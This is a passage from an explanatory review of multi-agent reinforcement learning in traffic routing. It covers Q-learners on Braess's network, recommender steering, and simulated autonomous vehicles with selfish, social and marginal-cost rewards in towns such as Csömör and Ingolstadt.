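The second column could describe the same city with twice as many drivers and the same learning rule. Its traffic keeps swinging between 7 and 93 per cent, and average travel time is about 74 per cent above the optimum. For still larger values of a, travel time approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible on these roads. The price of anarchy here is 1, so a planner who looked only at the equilibrium would miss this inefficiency.

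Chotibut and colleagues proved that if the two roads differ, traffic always becomes chaotic when a is large enough. The traffic patterns from many starting points then repeatedly become nearly identical and separate again, without ever converging.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share on each road is exactly the equilibrium share, even when traffic swings chaotically from day to day. A researcher who reported only average flows would conclude that the drivers had found the equilibrium, although traffic might not match it on any single day. The difference would show up in average travel time, because drivers lose more time on crowded days than they save on quiet ones.

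This is consistent with the no-regret theorem, because drivers with a fixed learning rate still have regret. In this model, their average regret equals the number of drivers multiplied by the average squared deviation from the equilibrium share. A learning rate that shrinks over time would eventually restore the guarantee, but Chotibut and colleagues point out that this can take arbitrarily long with many drivers and never happens if demand keeps growing at a suitable pace.

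People are less uniform than these drivers. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (2005), Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues summarise earlier laboratory experiments on route choice in which 44 per cent of participants tended to change route after a bad trip and 14 per cent tended to do the reverse. Others, who hardly reacted, had the shortest travel times on average. Such differences dampen overreaction, which may be why traffic fluctuated around the user equilibrium instead of swinging from one road to the other. A fleet of cars running the same software would lack these differences unless its designers built them in.

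### Braess's network

In Chotibut and colleagues' game, the equilibrium is already optimal, so failing to settle there can only make the outcome worse. In case C, failing to settle could improve it. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) tested this on Braess's network, where an extra link makes everyone slower.

Drivers can choose among three routes. "Up" starts on a road that gets slower with traffic and continues on one that always takes 1 unit of time. "Down" has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. "Cross" uses the extra link, which takes no time, to combine the two congestible roads and avoid both fixed ones. If u, d and c are the shares of drivers on up, down and cross, the travel times are:

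- Up: 1 + u + c, which equals 2 − d
- Down: 1 + d + c, which equals 2 − u
- Cross: u + d + 2c, which equals 1 + c

Cross is therefore faster than up by u and faster than down by d, so it is never slower than either, whatever the other drivers do. If everyone takes cross, c is 1 and each trip takes 2, whereas each trip would take only 1.5 if half the drivers took up and half took down.

The even split is a Pareto improvement, but it is fragile. With 100 drivers, the first to switch from up to cross would cut their trip from 1.5 to 1.01. When everyone is on cross, on the other hand, a driver who switches to up still needs 2 and gains nothing. (With finitely many drivers, one on up, one on down or one on each is also an equilibrium, but the average time is still at least 1.98.)

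### How outdated estimates beat the equilibrium

Carissimo and colleagues let 100 Q-learners play this game for 100,000 rounds and repeated each setting 40 times. Each agent observed only its own travel time. Throughout each run, the agents picked a route at random on 1 per cent of trips. In the basic version, each agent updated only its estimate for the route it had just taken.

Traffic didn't settle at the equilibrium but repeatedly jumped from near it towards the optimum, then gradually deteriorated again. Petrol prices show similar sawtooth patterns, which economists call Edgeworth cycles. The average travel time was below the equilibrium value of 2 and was lowest with learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. At a rate of 0.01, the cycles were much longer, with long flat stretches near the equilibrium.

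This example uses invented numbers to show one cycle. Suppose all 100 drivers are on cross and their estimates for it are climbing towards 2. Most of them remember up or down as taking slightly less than 2, from an earlier trip when a few drivers were off cross. Everyone on cross has the same travel time, so their estimates rise almost in step, and in some round many drivers' estimates for cross exceed the time they remember for another route. Say 40 drivers switch to up and 40 to down.

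Up and down now take 1.6, less than the drivers expected, so they stay on those routes. Cross takes only 1.2, but their estimate for it is still about 2, because they last updated it when everyone was taking that route. The average trip takes 1.52, close to the optimum, and stays near that level as long as most drivers keep the outdated estimate.

Exploration corrects it one driver at a time. About once every four rounds, one of the 80 drivers on up and down tries cross at random and finds that it takes 1.21. With a learning rate of 0.6, that trip lowers the driver's estimate for cross from 2 to about 1.53. This is less than the 1.6 on the driver's previous route, so the driver stays on cross. Each driver who returns adds 0.01 to the travel time on cross and on one of the other two routes. Travel times slowly rise back towards 2, and the cycle can begin again.

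To test the role of outdated estimates, Carissimo and colleagues gave agents feedback on the routes they had not taken, with a separate learning rate β. When β was as high as the ordinary learning rate, all three estimates stayed current and the cycles disappeared. In the example, the 80 drivers would immediately see that cross takes 1.2 and go back to it. Because cross is never slower than the other routes, well-informed drivers end up at the equilibrium. Each driver still gains by using this feedback when it is available.

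Full information doesn't stabilise every network. On Braess's network the same route is always fastest. Drivers in Chotibut and colleagues' model also know the delay on both roads, but the faster road changes from day to day, and when all the drivers react strongly, too many of them keep switching to the faster road.

### The designers' game

Carissimo and colleagues then asked whether the designers of such agents would choose the learning rate that is best for everyone. They gave 99 agents the same rate, varied the remaining agent's rate and compared its travel time with the average. When the others used 0.6, roughly the best rate for the group, the remaining agent did best at about 0.01.

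A slow learner averages over many trips, so one lucky or unlucky trip hardly affects it. It can learn that cross is the fastest route on average and stay on it while the others switch back and forth. It benefits most in the part of each cycle when the others leave cross nearly empty.

The advantage reverses when the other agents use rates below about 0.05. A single agent then gains from a high rate such as 0.5, because it adapts to changes faster than they do. Carissimo and colleagues found no common learning rate or exploration rate that a single designer would have no reason to change. They expect competing designers to end up with a mixture of fast and slow learners and little or no improvement on the equilibrium. They did not calculate that mixture, so this part of their conclusion is less certain than the instability of 0.6.

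Their title calls the result collusion. It meets the first of the two conditions for cooperation set out at the start, but not the second. Average travel time is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, provided the identical agents share the gain about equally over a long run. But the improvement isn't stable when agents are free to deviate. A driver on up could go faster at once by taking cross, and a designer could gain by changing one number in the software. The drivers leave room for each other because they misjudge how long cross takes.

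A single company that controlled all the cars could set every learning rate to 0.6 and keep it there. Carissimo and colleagues note that this would not require the cars to communicate or the company to control their routes centrally. But the company would have to control the cars' learning centrally and withhold better information from them.

### The price of learning

If learning rates differ, the benefits of a new road or line may go mostly to some commuters. Michailidis and colleagues studied this with a measure they call the price of learning, which is the expected total travel cost at a given moment in training divided by the cost at the system optimum. On Braess's network, the price of learning is 4/3 at equilibrium, so a lower value means that the expected total travel cost is lower than at equilibrium.

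Their version of the network has two starting points with 100 commuters each. The extra link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400. The commuters are Q-learners that explore less and less over 10,000 rounds. When all learned at the same rate, they converged to a total cost between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage.

Michailidis and colleagues then kept the average learning rate at 0.2 but let one group learn up to five times as fast as the other (rates of about 0.33 and 0.07 at the extreme). The faster group had shorter trips throughout training, including at the end. The price of learning stayed about the same, so a planner who looked only at total travel time would have missed the inequality.

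In Carissimo and colleagues' experiment, the slow learner gained instead. In that experiment, one agent deviated and exploration never stopped, whereas here half the population learned faster and exploration faded. These differences could explain the opposite results. When exploration fades, commuters who discover a good route early may keep it, while slow learners may stop exploring before their estimates become accurate. Neither study tested this explanation, but together they show that neither fast nor slow learning is always an advantage.

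The Amsterdam metro is a harder test of the idea that an efficient equilibrium is enough. The optimal equilibrium mentioned earlier, with a total cost of 9,700, is for the network before the North–South line opened. The equilibrium is also optimal with that line, at a total cost of 7,349, and with a hypothetical further line from the west of the city via Amstel station, at 6,648. The difference in average cost between commuters from the west and the east falls from 27 to 13.75 and then to 4.52. In theory, each new line therefore makes the network both faster and fairer.

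With equal learning rates, the commuters eventually reached the efficient total, after a period in which costs were well above it. With very unequal rates, this period lasted thousands of rounds. After the North–South line opened, commuters from the west ended up with longer trips than the equilibrium predicts whenever those from the east learned faster. With the hypothetical line, for some combinations of learning rates, the commuters never reached the efficient total and the price of learning levelled off above 1.

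The metro is a case A game, so these failures come from the learning process, not from a conflict of interest. A different reward might still help, for example by making differences between routes easier to detect, but so might a different learning rate.

### Same rewards, different signals

Information can also move the outcome in the other direction. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) left the rewards on Braess's network unchanged and added a recommender, a program that sends each driver a signal before every trip. The signal is just a label, such as a colour. The drivers are Q-learners that keep a separate set of estimates for each signal and are free to respond to it however they like.

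The recommender has access to all these estimates. To steer a driver onto the up route, it uses a signal under which that driver currently ranks up first. If several signals qualify, it picks the one where the coming trip will most strengthen that ranking. If the driver will take cross whatever the signal, it picks the one where the trip will most worsen the driver's estimate of cross. The three researchers describe this as "tricking" the learners into believing that cross is worse than it is.

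More signals give the recommender more to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver has a 10 per cent chance of ranking "up" first under any given signal, independently of the other signals. The chance that the driver doesn't rank "up" first under any of them is 73 per cent with 3 signals and about 1 in 18,000 with 93.

The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds with 100 to 900 drivers, and exploration faded to zero. Traffic converged very close to the optimum with 93 signals, but with 3 signals it did only about as well as with no recommendations, converging slightly faster. Random recommendations were worse than none, and with 3 random signals the drivers ended up at the inefficient equilibrium.

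The same reward therefore led to nearly the best or the worst outcome, depending on what the agents observed. This is a problem for any study that credits a good result to its reward without varying anything else. However, the steered traffic is no more stable than the cycles, because a driver who ignored the signals and always took cross would need little more than 1 unit of time while the others needed 1.5. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that no-regret learners could not be steered this way, because they would reach the Nash equilibrium in this game. They also acknowledge that a recommender that knows every driver's estimates is unrealistic. Such a recommender is close to a central controller, although it never chooses a route for anyone.

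### Taking turns

The Q-learners on Braess's network can't return a favour or punish a selfish choice. People can, and sometimes do. Helbing and colleagues had pairs of participants choose between a freeway and a side road at least 300 times, with these payoffs:

| Choices | Payoff on the freeway | Payoff on the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the freeway | 0 each | – |
| One takes each road | 300 | −100 |
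| Both take the side road | – | −200 each |

A driver earns more points on the freeway whatever the other driver does, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to take it and get nothing. If they split up, they earn 200 points between them, but the driver on the side road loses 100, so no outcome of a single round is better for both than the equilibrium. But if they take turns on the freeway, each averages 100 points per round.

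Of the 24 pairs, 17 eventually took turns and kept doing so. A player who broke the pattern by staying on the freeway could earn 300 points over two rounds instead of 200, but the other could respond by staying there too, which brought both back to 0. Repetition and memory thus turned a case C game into one with a better stable outcome, as the folk theorems allow. However, the instructions included a hint that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions", which made people change routes 75 per cent more often than in control experiments.

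Helbing and colleagues reproduced turn-taking with a simple learning model. Each simulated driver has one response to each situation, for instance "if I was on the freeway and the other was not, stay". If the driver's average payoff since the last time this situation arose is below the recent average, the driver switches to the opposite response. The driver also switches at random occasionally, and cooperation never emerged without these random switches.

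The reward in this model is purely selfish, but the learning rule also helps the drivers settle on cooperation. Random switching becomes rarer as the average payoff rises and stops at 100 points, the most that both players can average, so the drivers stop experimenting when they have found the cooperative solution. Helbing and colleagues report that cooperation could break down from time to time if some random switching continued.

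Turn-taking also becomes much harder with more drivers. Before it can start, half the drivers must happen to switch from the first road to the second while the other half switch the opposite way. Helbing and colleagues calculate the expected waiting time for N drivers as

T = 2^N · ((N/2)!)² / N! · 1/(r₁r₂ … r_N)

where rᵢ is the share of rounds in which driver i changes route. If everyone changes route in one round out of five, two drivers wait about 50 rounds and four wait about 1,700. Ten drivers would wait about 40 million rounds, or more than 100,000 years of daily commuting. Helbing and colleagues accordingly consider spontaneous turn-taking unlikely in real traffic, where conditions change long before drivers could discover it. They propose a guidance system that would assign the turns and charge drivers who take the faster route out of turn.

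## What happens when selfish learning vehicles choose routes in simulated road networks?

On Braess's network, Q-learners with outdated estimates had shorter trips than at equilibrium. On roads that AVs share with human drivers, imperfect learning can also make everyone's trip longer. Bad traffic among selfish agents can have three causes, which call for different remedies:

- **The only equilibrium is inefficient (case C).** The reward or the road then has to change.
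- **The agents settle at the worse of two equilibria (case B).** A different starting point might be enough to prevent this.
- **The agents fail to converge.** A selfish reward might then work well with a better algorithm or longer training.

Average travel time alone doesn't show which of these has happened. Most of the experiments come from one group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, so they share many assumptions and don't independently confirm each other.

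*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's main tool, a program that runs SUMO once for each simulated day. At first all the drivers are human, and they learn from experience until their choices stabilise. Some of them then switch to AVs, which learn which routes to take by reinforcement learning. Each vehicle chooses from a short list of routes when it departs and can't switch routes on the way. AVs accelerate and brake exactly like HVs, so any change in traffic comes from the choice of route.

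### Two routes and a yield sign

Psarou and colleagues' case B game with 22 drivers has two equilibria because drivers on the short route must yield to those from the long one. In one equilibrium, everyone takes the short route and nobody has to wait. In the other, everyone takes the long route, and a driver who switched to the short one alone would lose more time at the yield sign than the shorter distance saves.

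The original paper's text and one of its figures are inconsistent about which equilibrium is optimal. A follow-up study, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the optimal equilibrium is on the short route, which all the simulated human drivers learned to take within 200 days. In runs where nearly everyone took that route, trips averaged about 58 seconds for AVs and 51 for human drivers.

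In the original experiment, a single autonomous vehicle (AV) found the best route with every algorithm that Psarou and colleagues tested. When ten of the 22 drivers switched to AVs, only two algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, reached the optimum within 8,000 simulated days, about 22 years of daily commuting. Some algorithms had trouble with as few as four AVs. The road and the reward were the same in every case, so the difficulty came from several agents learning at once.

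These are the main algorithms in the routing studies:

| Algorithm | How it learns |
|---|---|
| UCB | Each agent averages its past results for each route and gives a bonus to routes it has seldom tried |
| IQL or IDQN | Each agent does Q-learning on its own, usually with a neural network |
| IPPO | Each agent adjusts its own route probabilities in steps of limited size |
| MAPPO | Works like IPPO, but agents share information during training to evaluate their choices |
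| VDN | Agents learn individual values that add up to a value for the whole team |
| QMIX | Works like VDN, but a neural network combines the individual values more flexibly |

IPPO and MAPPO both limit how much a policy can change in one update. This may have helped, since large learning steps can prevent convergence even in a simple routing game. But the algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

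In the follow-up, the AVs' slow learning lengthened other drivers' trips. After a few hundred days of training with a selfish reward, ten AVs averaged between 62 and 66 seconds, depending on the algorithm. The 12 human drivers averaged between 61 and 70 seconds, at least 10 seconds more than when nearly everyone took the short route. MAPPO was among the algorithms that fell short, although it reached the optimum in the original experiment, so some of these failures are probably due to too little training.

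### The game the AVs actually played

If all 22 drivers were free to choose, the game would belong to case B. But the 12 human drivers stayed on the short route while the AVs learned. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of routes that the ten AVs could take and found only one equilibrium, in which every AV takes the short route. It is also the system optimum.

The AVs were therefore playing a case A game. They had no worse equilibrium to settle at, so their poor results came from failing to converge. The experiment does not show that selfish interests conflict on this road.

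The yield sign helps explain why such a simple game is hard to learn. In one combination of route choices that Psarou and colleagues examined, half the AVs took each route. One AV on the short route would have arrived 21 seconds sooner without one of the AVs on the long route, and 9.6 seconds sooner without another. These are large delays for a trip of about a minute. So while the AVs are still exploring, the short route can look slow to an AV that tries it, even though it would be fast if the others took it too.

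Agents also choose with incomplete information. Each AV observes the routes only of vehicles that have already left, but the vehicle that caused the 9.6-second delay departed later. The same choice after the same observation can therefore lead to very different travel times.

Psarou and colleagues also let the human drivers resume learning. Traffic that had reached the optimum could then move to a worse state in which every driver lost time. Once both groups can change routes, everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium again, so the drivers seem to have settled into the worse equilibrium. The result also shows that the good equilibrium isn't always secure. No driver gains by being the only one to leave it, but if several drivers explore or react to a bad day at once, the long route can become the better choice for the rest.

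Centralised training sped up convergence in some cases. Psarou and colleagues note that it reduces privacy, because drivers have to share data about their trips. It also goes beyond reward design, even if each car chooses its own route after training.

### Larger networks and a human baseline

Psarou, Akman and colleagues report that policies also often fail to converge to an optimal solution, or take very long to do so, in networks more complex than the one with two routes and 22 drivers. They report this in *Position*, a later version of the original paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

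*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 29 road networks and compared four learning algorithms with three baselines, including simulated human drivers. Learned routing beat the human baseline only in the town of Saint-Arnoult, where QMIX did so in two of three runs.

Even that success is weak evidence about selfish rewards, because QMIX is designed for agents that share a reward. Failing to beat the human baseline also does not necessarily mean that the agents learned badly. If human drivers are already close to user equilibrium, a selfish AV that takes over one of their trips can at best do about as well, so in theory even perfect learners would not beat the baseline. Only results clearly worse than the baseline indicate poor learning.

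The ranking of algorithms also changes with the network. In an example that Akman and colleagues ran with RouteRL, 20 of 100 drivers in part of Ingolstadt, Germany, switched to selfish AVs, and the AVs trained with IQL earned the highest rewards. On the two-route network, only IPPO and MAPPO reached the optimum. Findings about selfish rewards from one algorithm and one network may therefore not apply to others.

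### Selfish, social and hostile rewards in Csömör

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared different rewards in a larger simulation. It simulated 1,200 drivers on the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with four origin-destination pairs and three routes for each pair. After 1,000 simulated days, 377 drivers switched to AVs. The AVs trained for 3,000 days while the human drivers' habits stayed fixed, and then for another 2,000 days while both groups learned. Each AV was an independent learner, with its own deep Q-network trained only on its own trips.

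The rewards combine four travel times: the AV's own, the average for all AVs, the average for human drivers and the average for everyone. The table shows how much shorter trips were than before the switch, averaged over three runs. Negative numbers mean longer trips.

| What the AV tries to do | AVs | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten its own trip | 4.6% | −0.7% | 1.0% |
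| Collaborative: shorten its own trip and those of other AVs | 4.3% | −0.7% | 0.9% |
| Social: shorten its own trip and everyone's | 4.2% | −0.7% | 0.9% |
| Competitive: shorten its own trip and lengthen those of human drivers | 4.6% | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| Altruistic: shorten everyone's trips | −23.1% | 0.3% | −7.1% |
| Malicious: lengthen human drivers' trips | −36.3% | −5.4% | −15.1% |

Selfish autonomous vehicles (AVs) made traffic as a whole slightly faster but slowed human drivers by 0.7 per cent on average, and by more on some trips than others, so the change was not a Pareto improvement. AVs crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to the worst one.

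Part of the AVs' gain probably comes from how the simulation models human drivers. They choose routes at random, with higher probabilities for faster routes. Between one origin and destination, the three routes take 0.78, 2.36 and 2.95 minutes on empty roads. If the formula for these probabilities uses minutes, human drivers there would take the fastest route 42 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on how sensitive they are to delay. An AV can beat them by choosing the fastest route more consistently.

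The first four rewards had almost the same effect, although one of them values human drivers' time and another penalises it. This may be because the averages in the rewards cover all vehicles that leave within five minutes of the AV, and about 200 vehicles depart in a typical ten-minute window. The social reward therefore counts a second of delay to one other driver only about a two-hundredth as much as a second of the AV's own time, which makes the AV almost selfish in practice.

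The same arithmetic may explain why the altruistic AVs made overall traffic 7 per cent slower, even though they were rewarded for making it faster. If an AV shortens its own trip by a minute, its reward improves by only about 0.3 seconds, which is hard to detect while 200 other travel times vary. The AVs could have avoided the slowdown by keeping the routes of the drivers they replaced, so they most likely failed to learn. Even a reward that correctly measures the common good can therefore give agents little information about how to achieve it.

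The experiment doesn't establish any of the three causes for the selfish AVs. Akman and colleagues computed neither the user equilibrium nor the system optimum, so it is unclear how close the AVs came to either. The results do show that AVs can make human drivers worse off even when total travel time falls. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of the same kind in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. When AVs made up 40 per cent of vehicles in simulated Ingolstadt traffic, their selfish routing lengthened other vehicles' trips by 1.7 per cent.

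### When a fleet gains at human drivers' expense

A company that controls many AVs could minimise their total travel time instead of letting each car minimise its own. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated such fleets without reinforcement learning in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*. Each day the operator predicts exactly how many human drivers will take each of two routes, then divides its own cars between them to best serve its goal.

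In the standard setting, 1,000 drivers cross a river by a short route A or a longer route B with more capacity. With q vehicles on a route, the travel times in minutes are

t_A = 5(1 + (q/500)²) and t_B = 15(1 + (q/800)²)

Human drivers in this model have fixed personal tastes as well as experience of travel times. Some prefer route B even if it takes several minutes longer. The formulas give these approximate results, assuming that drivers estimate travel times correctly:

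| | Share on route A | Time on A | Time on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 76% | 16.4 min | 16.4 min | 16.4 min |
| Human drivers with personal tastes | 66% | 13.8 min | 17.6 min | 15.1 min |
| System optimum | 60% | 12.1 min | 18.8 min | 14.8 min |

If drivers care only about travel time, this is a case C game with a price of anarchy of about 1.11. Drivers' personal tastes happen to make route A less crowded than it would be at the user equilibrium, which keeps traffic close to the optimum.

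A small selfish fleet can exploit this by sending all its cars along route A. With a fleet share of 10 per cent, the same formulas give an average fleet trip of about 14.2 minutes, down from 15.1. The human drivers' average trip lengthens from 15.1 to about 15.3 minutes, even after some of them move to route B. Total travel time rises slightly because the fleet pushes traffic towards the inefficient equilibrium. This fits the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, in which small selfish fleets gained at human drivers' expense and made the system less efficient.

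A large fleet behaves differently because its cars delay one another. To keep its average travel time down, the operator sends some of them along route B, which leaves more room on A. Jamróz and colleagues put the threshold for this behaviour at a fleet share of around 25 per cent. Above it, fleet cars and human drivers both travel faster than before the fleet arrived, and the human drivers gain more. If the fleet includes every car, its selfish optimum is also the system optimum. But travel times become less equal, since drivers on route B need almost seven minutes more than those on A.

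The operator has perfect information and learns nothing, so the harm from a small fleet comes from an inefficient equilibrium, not from poor learning. The benefit from a large fleet comes from central control, because AVs that each minimised their own travel time would keep crowding onto route A as their share grew. Treating a group as one player made the bargaining game over road width look more cooperative in the same way.

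The losses also depend on human drivers' route preferences and on how heavy traffic is. When those preferences are weaker, human drivers have already filled the faster route, so a selfish fleet has little to exploit. The fleet then tends to reduce travel times for both itself and human drivers, especially if it is large. Human drivers lose more as the fleet grows in modest traffic, but the fleet has little to gain in very heavy traffic.

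Jamróz and colleagues then let drivers choose each day whether to join the fleet. If joining offered no benefit besides travel time, a selfish fleet typically ended up with about 20 per cent of drivers, a range in which human drivers are worse off. Fleets that deliberately slowed human drivers attracted the largest market shares. An operator that wants customers may therefore have a reason to choose a reward that is worse for human drivers than the selfish one. The model of switching is simplified, so this result is more a warning about incentives than a forecast.

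### The case against alarm

The 22 years in which the algorithms failed to reach the optimum were simulated. Companies can train AVs in simulation before putting them on the road, so a city would not necessarily have to endure 22 years of bad traffic. In the Csömör experiment, 6,000 simulated days took about 18 hours of computing, so at the same speed 8,000 days, or about 22 years, would take about 24 hours.

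An AV also doesn't have to learn its routes from scratch. On the two-route network, the human drivers had already found the optimum before ten of them switched to AVs. AVs that copied their routes and changed them only for a clear gain would have stayed at that optimum. Researchers could test this by starting the AVs with the human drivers' choices and limiting exploration.

Psarou and colleagues reply that current simulators are not realistic enough to train AVs fully, so AVs would have to learn partly on real roads, where they would disadvantage other drivers. Human drivers would also react to the AVs after deployment, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. On the two-route network, human adaptation could undo a good outcome, but in Csömör the AVs' learning mostly became more stable after human drivers started to adapt.

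The simulations also leave out ways in which real drivers relieve congestion. Demand is fixed from day to day, so nobody leaves earlier, takes the train or stays at home, and each driver has only two or three routes. Flexible demand and more routes could reduce the harm at equilibrium, but could also make the equilibrium harder to find, because the agents would have a less regular environment to learn in and more options to explore.

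The size of the network also matters. With 22 drivers, each makes up almost 5 per cent of the traffic, and one car at a yield sign can delay another by a third of its trip. In Csömör and Ingolstadt, selfish AVs lengthened other drivers' trips by less than 2 per cent on average. Delays that small could still matter if they fall on the same people every day, but a city would struggle to distinguish them from ordinary variation in traffic.

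## What changes when the reward includes the delay imposed on others?

Selfish AVs in Csömör and Ingolstadt lengthened other drivers' trips, which their reward did not count. The obvious remedy is to include those trips in the reward. In theory, this works if every driver accounts for the delay they impose on others, but a learning agent must first measure the delay it causes, and it may share the road with drivers who ignore the delay they cause.

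### Pigou's roads with a charge for delay

When a fraction x of the drivers use Pigou's narrow road, each of them spends x hours on it and delays the others by x hours in total. A driver who includes both counts 2x hours for the narrow road and 1 hour for the wide road. Drivers switch until 2x = 1, so half of them take each road. The average trip takes 45 minutes, and the system optimum is now also the equilibrium.

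On a road that takes f(x) hours when x drivers use it, an extra driver delays the others by a total of x · f′(x), known as the marginal cost. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) notes that if all drivers count this delay in full, they reach the lowest total travel time on any network, provided that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic.

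Drivers might also count only part of it. If they multiply the delay to others by a weight β, the narrow road costs (1 + β)x, and the share who take it is 1/(1 + β):

| Weight β | Share on the narrow road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 min |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55 min |
| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 min |
| 1 | 50% | 45 min |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7 min |

Even a weight of 0.1 achieves a third of the possible saving. Above 1, drivers avoid the narrow road too much.

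### Removing one car to see what it costs

No simple formula gives the delay that one car causes in a real network, but a simulation can measure it by running the same day without that car. In *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls*, Ramos, da Silva and colleagues credit this idea, called the difference reward, to Wolpert and Tumer. An agent's difference reward is the performance of the whole system minus its performance without that agent. If performance is the negative of total travel time, the difference reward is the negative of the sum of the agent's own travel time and the delay it causes everyone else.

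Psarou and colleagues use a version with an adjustable weight, which they call a marginal cost reward:

rᵢ = −eᵢ(u) − β · mᵢ(u), where mᵢ(u) = Σ (eⱼ(u) − eⱼ(u₋ᵢ))

Here u is everyone's choice of route, eᵢ is agent i's travel time, u₋ᵢ is the same traffic without agent i, and the sum runs over all other vehicles j. After each simulated day, the program removes one AV, sends every other vehicle along the same route at the same time as before, and records how the travel times change. It repeats this for every AV.

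The run without agent i is the same whichever route the agent took, so subtracting its result doesn't change which route is best, but it removes much of the variation the agent didn't cause. A difference reward therefore isolates the agent's own contribution, which the altruistic AVs in Csömör apparently couldn't detect.

When the weight β is 1, a change of route raises an agent's reward exactly when it lowers total travel time T. For other weights in a congestion game, a switch that raises an agent's reward lowers (1 − β)Φ + βT, where Φ is Rosenthal's potential. Raising β from 0 to 1 therefore moves the minimum of this quantity from the selfish equilibrium to the optimum. In the ten-driver version of Pigou's roads, nine or ten drivers take the narrow road at β = 0, six or seven at β = 0.5, and five at β = 1.

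*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) relates this kind of counterfactual to a similar charge in economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

### Faster learning where nobody's interests conflict

In October 2025, Psarou and colleagues tested such a reward on the two-route network with a yield sign. These are average trips in seconds after a few hundred days of training:

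| Algorithm | AVs, selfish reward | AVs, social reward | HVs, selfish reward | HVs, social reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

The results were similar when the traffic varied at random, and when AVs counted only the delay to other AVs.

The AVs' only equilibrium here is also the system optimum, so a selfish reward already favours the right outcome, and the social reward helps the AVs learn to reach it. An AV on the long route can hold up a car at the yield sign. Selfish rewards fall only for the delayed car, whereas the social reward also falls for the AV that caused the delay, which gives that AV a reason to change route even while the short route is still slow. This probably explains much of the improvement.

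The speed-up is smaller in computing time than in simulated days. With ten AVs, the social reward requires 11 simulator runs per day instead of one, so 300 days with it can take as much computing time as 3,300 days with the selfish reward. Psarou and colleagues compared the rewards after equal numbers of days.

Psarou and colleagues also argue that their reward preserves the equilibrium. Suppose switching routes changes an AV's own travel time by δ and the delay to others by ΔC, so its total cost changes by δ + βΔC, where β is the weight on others' delay. If δ and ΔC always have the same sign, the AV's best route remains best at every weight. They call this condition "aligned externality" and assume it holds. On this network, they found the same single equilibrium at every weight they tested up to 100.

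Psarou and colleagues suggest that the argument extends easily to larger networks, but its condition fails wherever interests conflict. On Pigou's roads, moving to the narrow road helps the driver and hurts everyone else. A social reward can help there only by changing the equilibrium, so the result depends heavily on the reward's weight. Most of their experiments on the small network used a weight of β = 200, which on Pigou's roads would leave the narrow road almost empty, with an average trip of 59.7 minutes.

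The two weights are not quite comparable, because this study applied the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1, to each driver's delay. If the delays are in seconds, as in the paper's examples, 5 seconds and 50 seconds both count as about 1. The reward in effect penalised the AVs for the number of drivers they delayed, and delaying one driver reduced it more than their own trip did.

Psarou and colleagues then tested the reward in the town of Saint-Arnoult, where the user equilibrium and the optimum differ. Ten of 111 drivers switched to AVs, which learned for 300 days with a weight of 0.3. Total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, or 0.02 per cent, which is less than the standard deviation of 16 seconds between the selfish runs. Six AVs saved time and four lost time. The ten AVs saved 7.2 seconds in total, of which 7.1 came from one AV with an unusually long trip. The HVs'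 total rose by about 2 seconds. The experiment is too small and too short to show that the reward helps where interests conflict.

### Ingolstadt and Provins

The October 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues is a harder test, with 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, France, each choosing among four routes. The human drivers learn for 300 days. Their habits then stay fixed, and some of them switch to AVs. Each AV learns independently using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The AVs train for 10,000 days and then drive for 100 more without learning. The delay to others enters the reward directly, without the hyperbolic tangent.

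The table shows how much shorter trips in Ingolstadt became after 40 per cent of drivers switched to AVs. Negative numbers mean longer trips, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Reward | AVs | HVs | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 3.74% ± 0.75 | −1.66% ± 0.19 | 0.50% ± 0.41 |
| Social (β = 0.1) | 3.79% ± 0.71 | −1.06% ± 0.17 | 0.88% ± 0.39 |

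The social reward cut the HVs' loss by 0.60 percentage points, more than three times either standard deviation. Even with only three seeds, this is fairly good evidence of a real effect. The improvement for all traffic is less certain because it is 0.38 points, about one standard deviation.

Psarou and colleagues also report that the AVs themselves are better off when they act socially. Their extra gain is 0.05 points, about a fifteenth of the standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these figures. The standard deviations are nearly the same for both rewards, which suggests that much of the variation comes from differences between seeds that affect both rewards alike. Subtracting one result from the other within each seed would remove that variation and might show whether the gain is real.

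A reward that leaves AVs no worse off and reduces HVs' loss by a third would still be useful, but whether it counts as cooperation depends on the baseline. Both groups do at least as well on average as they do with selfish AVs. However, HVs are still 1.06 per cent slower than before the AVs arrived, so the change is not a Pareto improvement over that earlier traffic.

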